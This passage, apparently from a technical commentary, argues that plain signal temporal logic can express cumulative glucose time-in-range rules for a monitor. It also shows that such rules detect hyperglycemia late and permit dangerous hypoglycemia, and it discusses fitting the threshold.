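Plain STL can express such totals for sampled signals over a finite window, although Chen and colleagues state that it cannot. The formula would have to list every set of readings that adds up to the total, which would make it too long to use. There are 20 ways to choose three readings from six, and about 10⁶⁹ ways to choose 72 from a day's 288.

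Their rules require glucose to be below 70 mg/dL for less than 4% of a 24-hour period, above 180 for less than 25%, and in between for at least 70%. In one simulated day, glucose was above 180 three times, for 170, 130 and 80 minutes. The total of 380 minutes exceeds the 360-minute limit, but the monitor could not confirm the violation until about 20:55. By then, the patient's glucose had already been high for six hours in total, so the rule suits a daily review better than an alarm.

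The rule also cannot replace a limit on how low glucose may go. It allows low glucose for up to four per cent of a day, or 57.6 minutes, so a patient could spend 55 minutes at 40 mg/dL, well within the range that causes seizures, without violating it. The pump rule that stops insulin when glucose falls below a fixed level covers that case.

Chen and colleagues took their numbers from diabetes guidelines, tested the monitor on 100 simulated traces per rule, and left learning such rules to future work. Fitting the total τ should not be hard. Raising it can only make "at least τ" harder to satisfy, so the enumerative method's binary search would work. But a bound fitted to ordinary recordings would reflect how long patients usually spend with low glucose, which may be longer than is safe.
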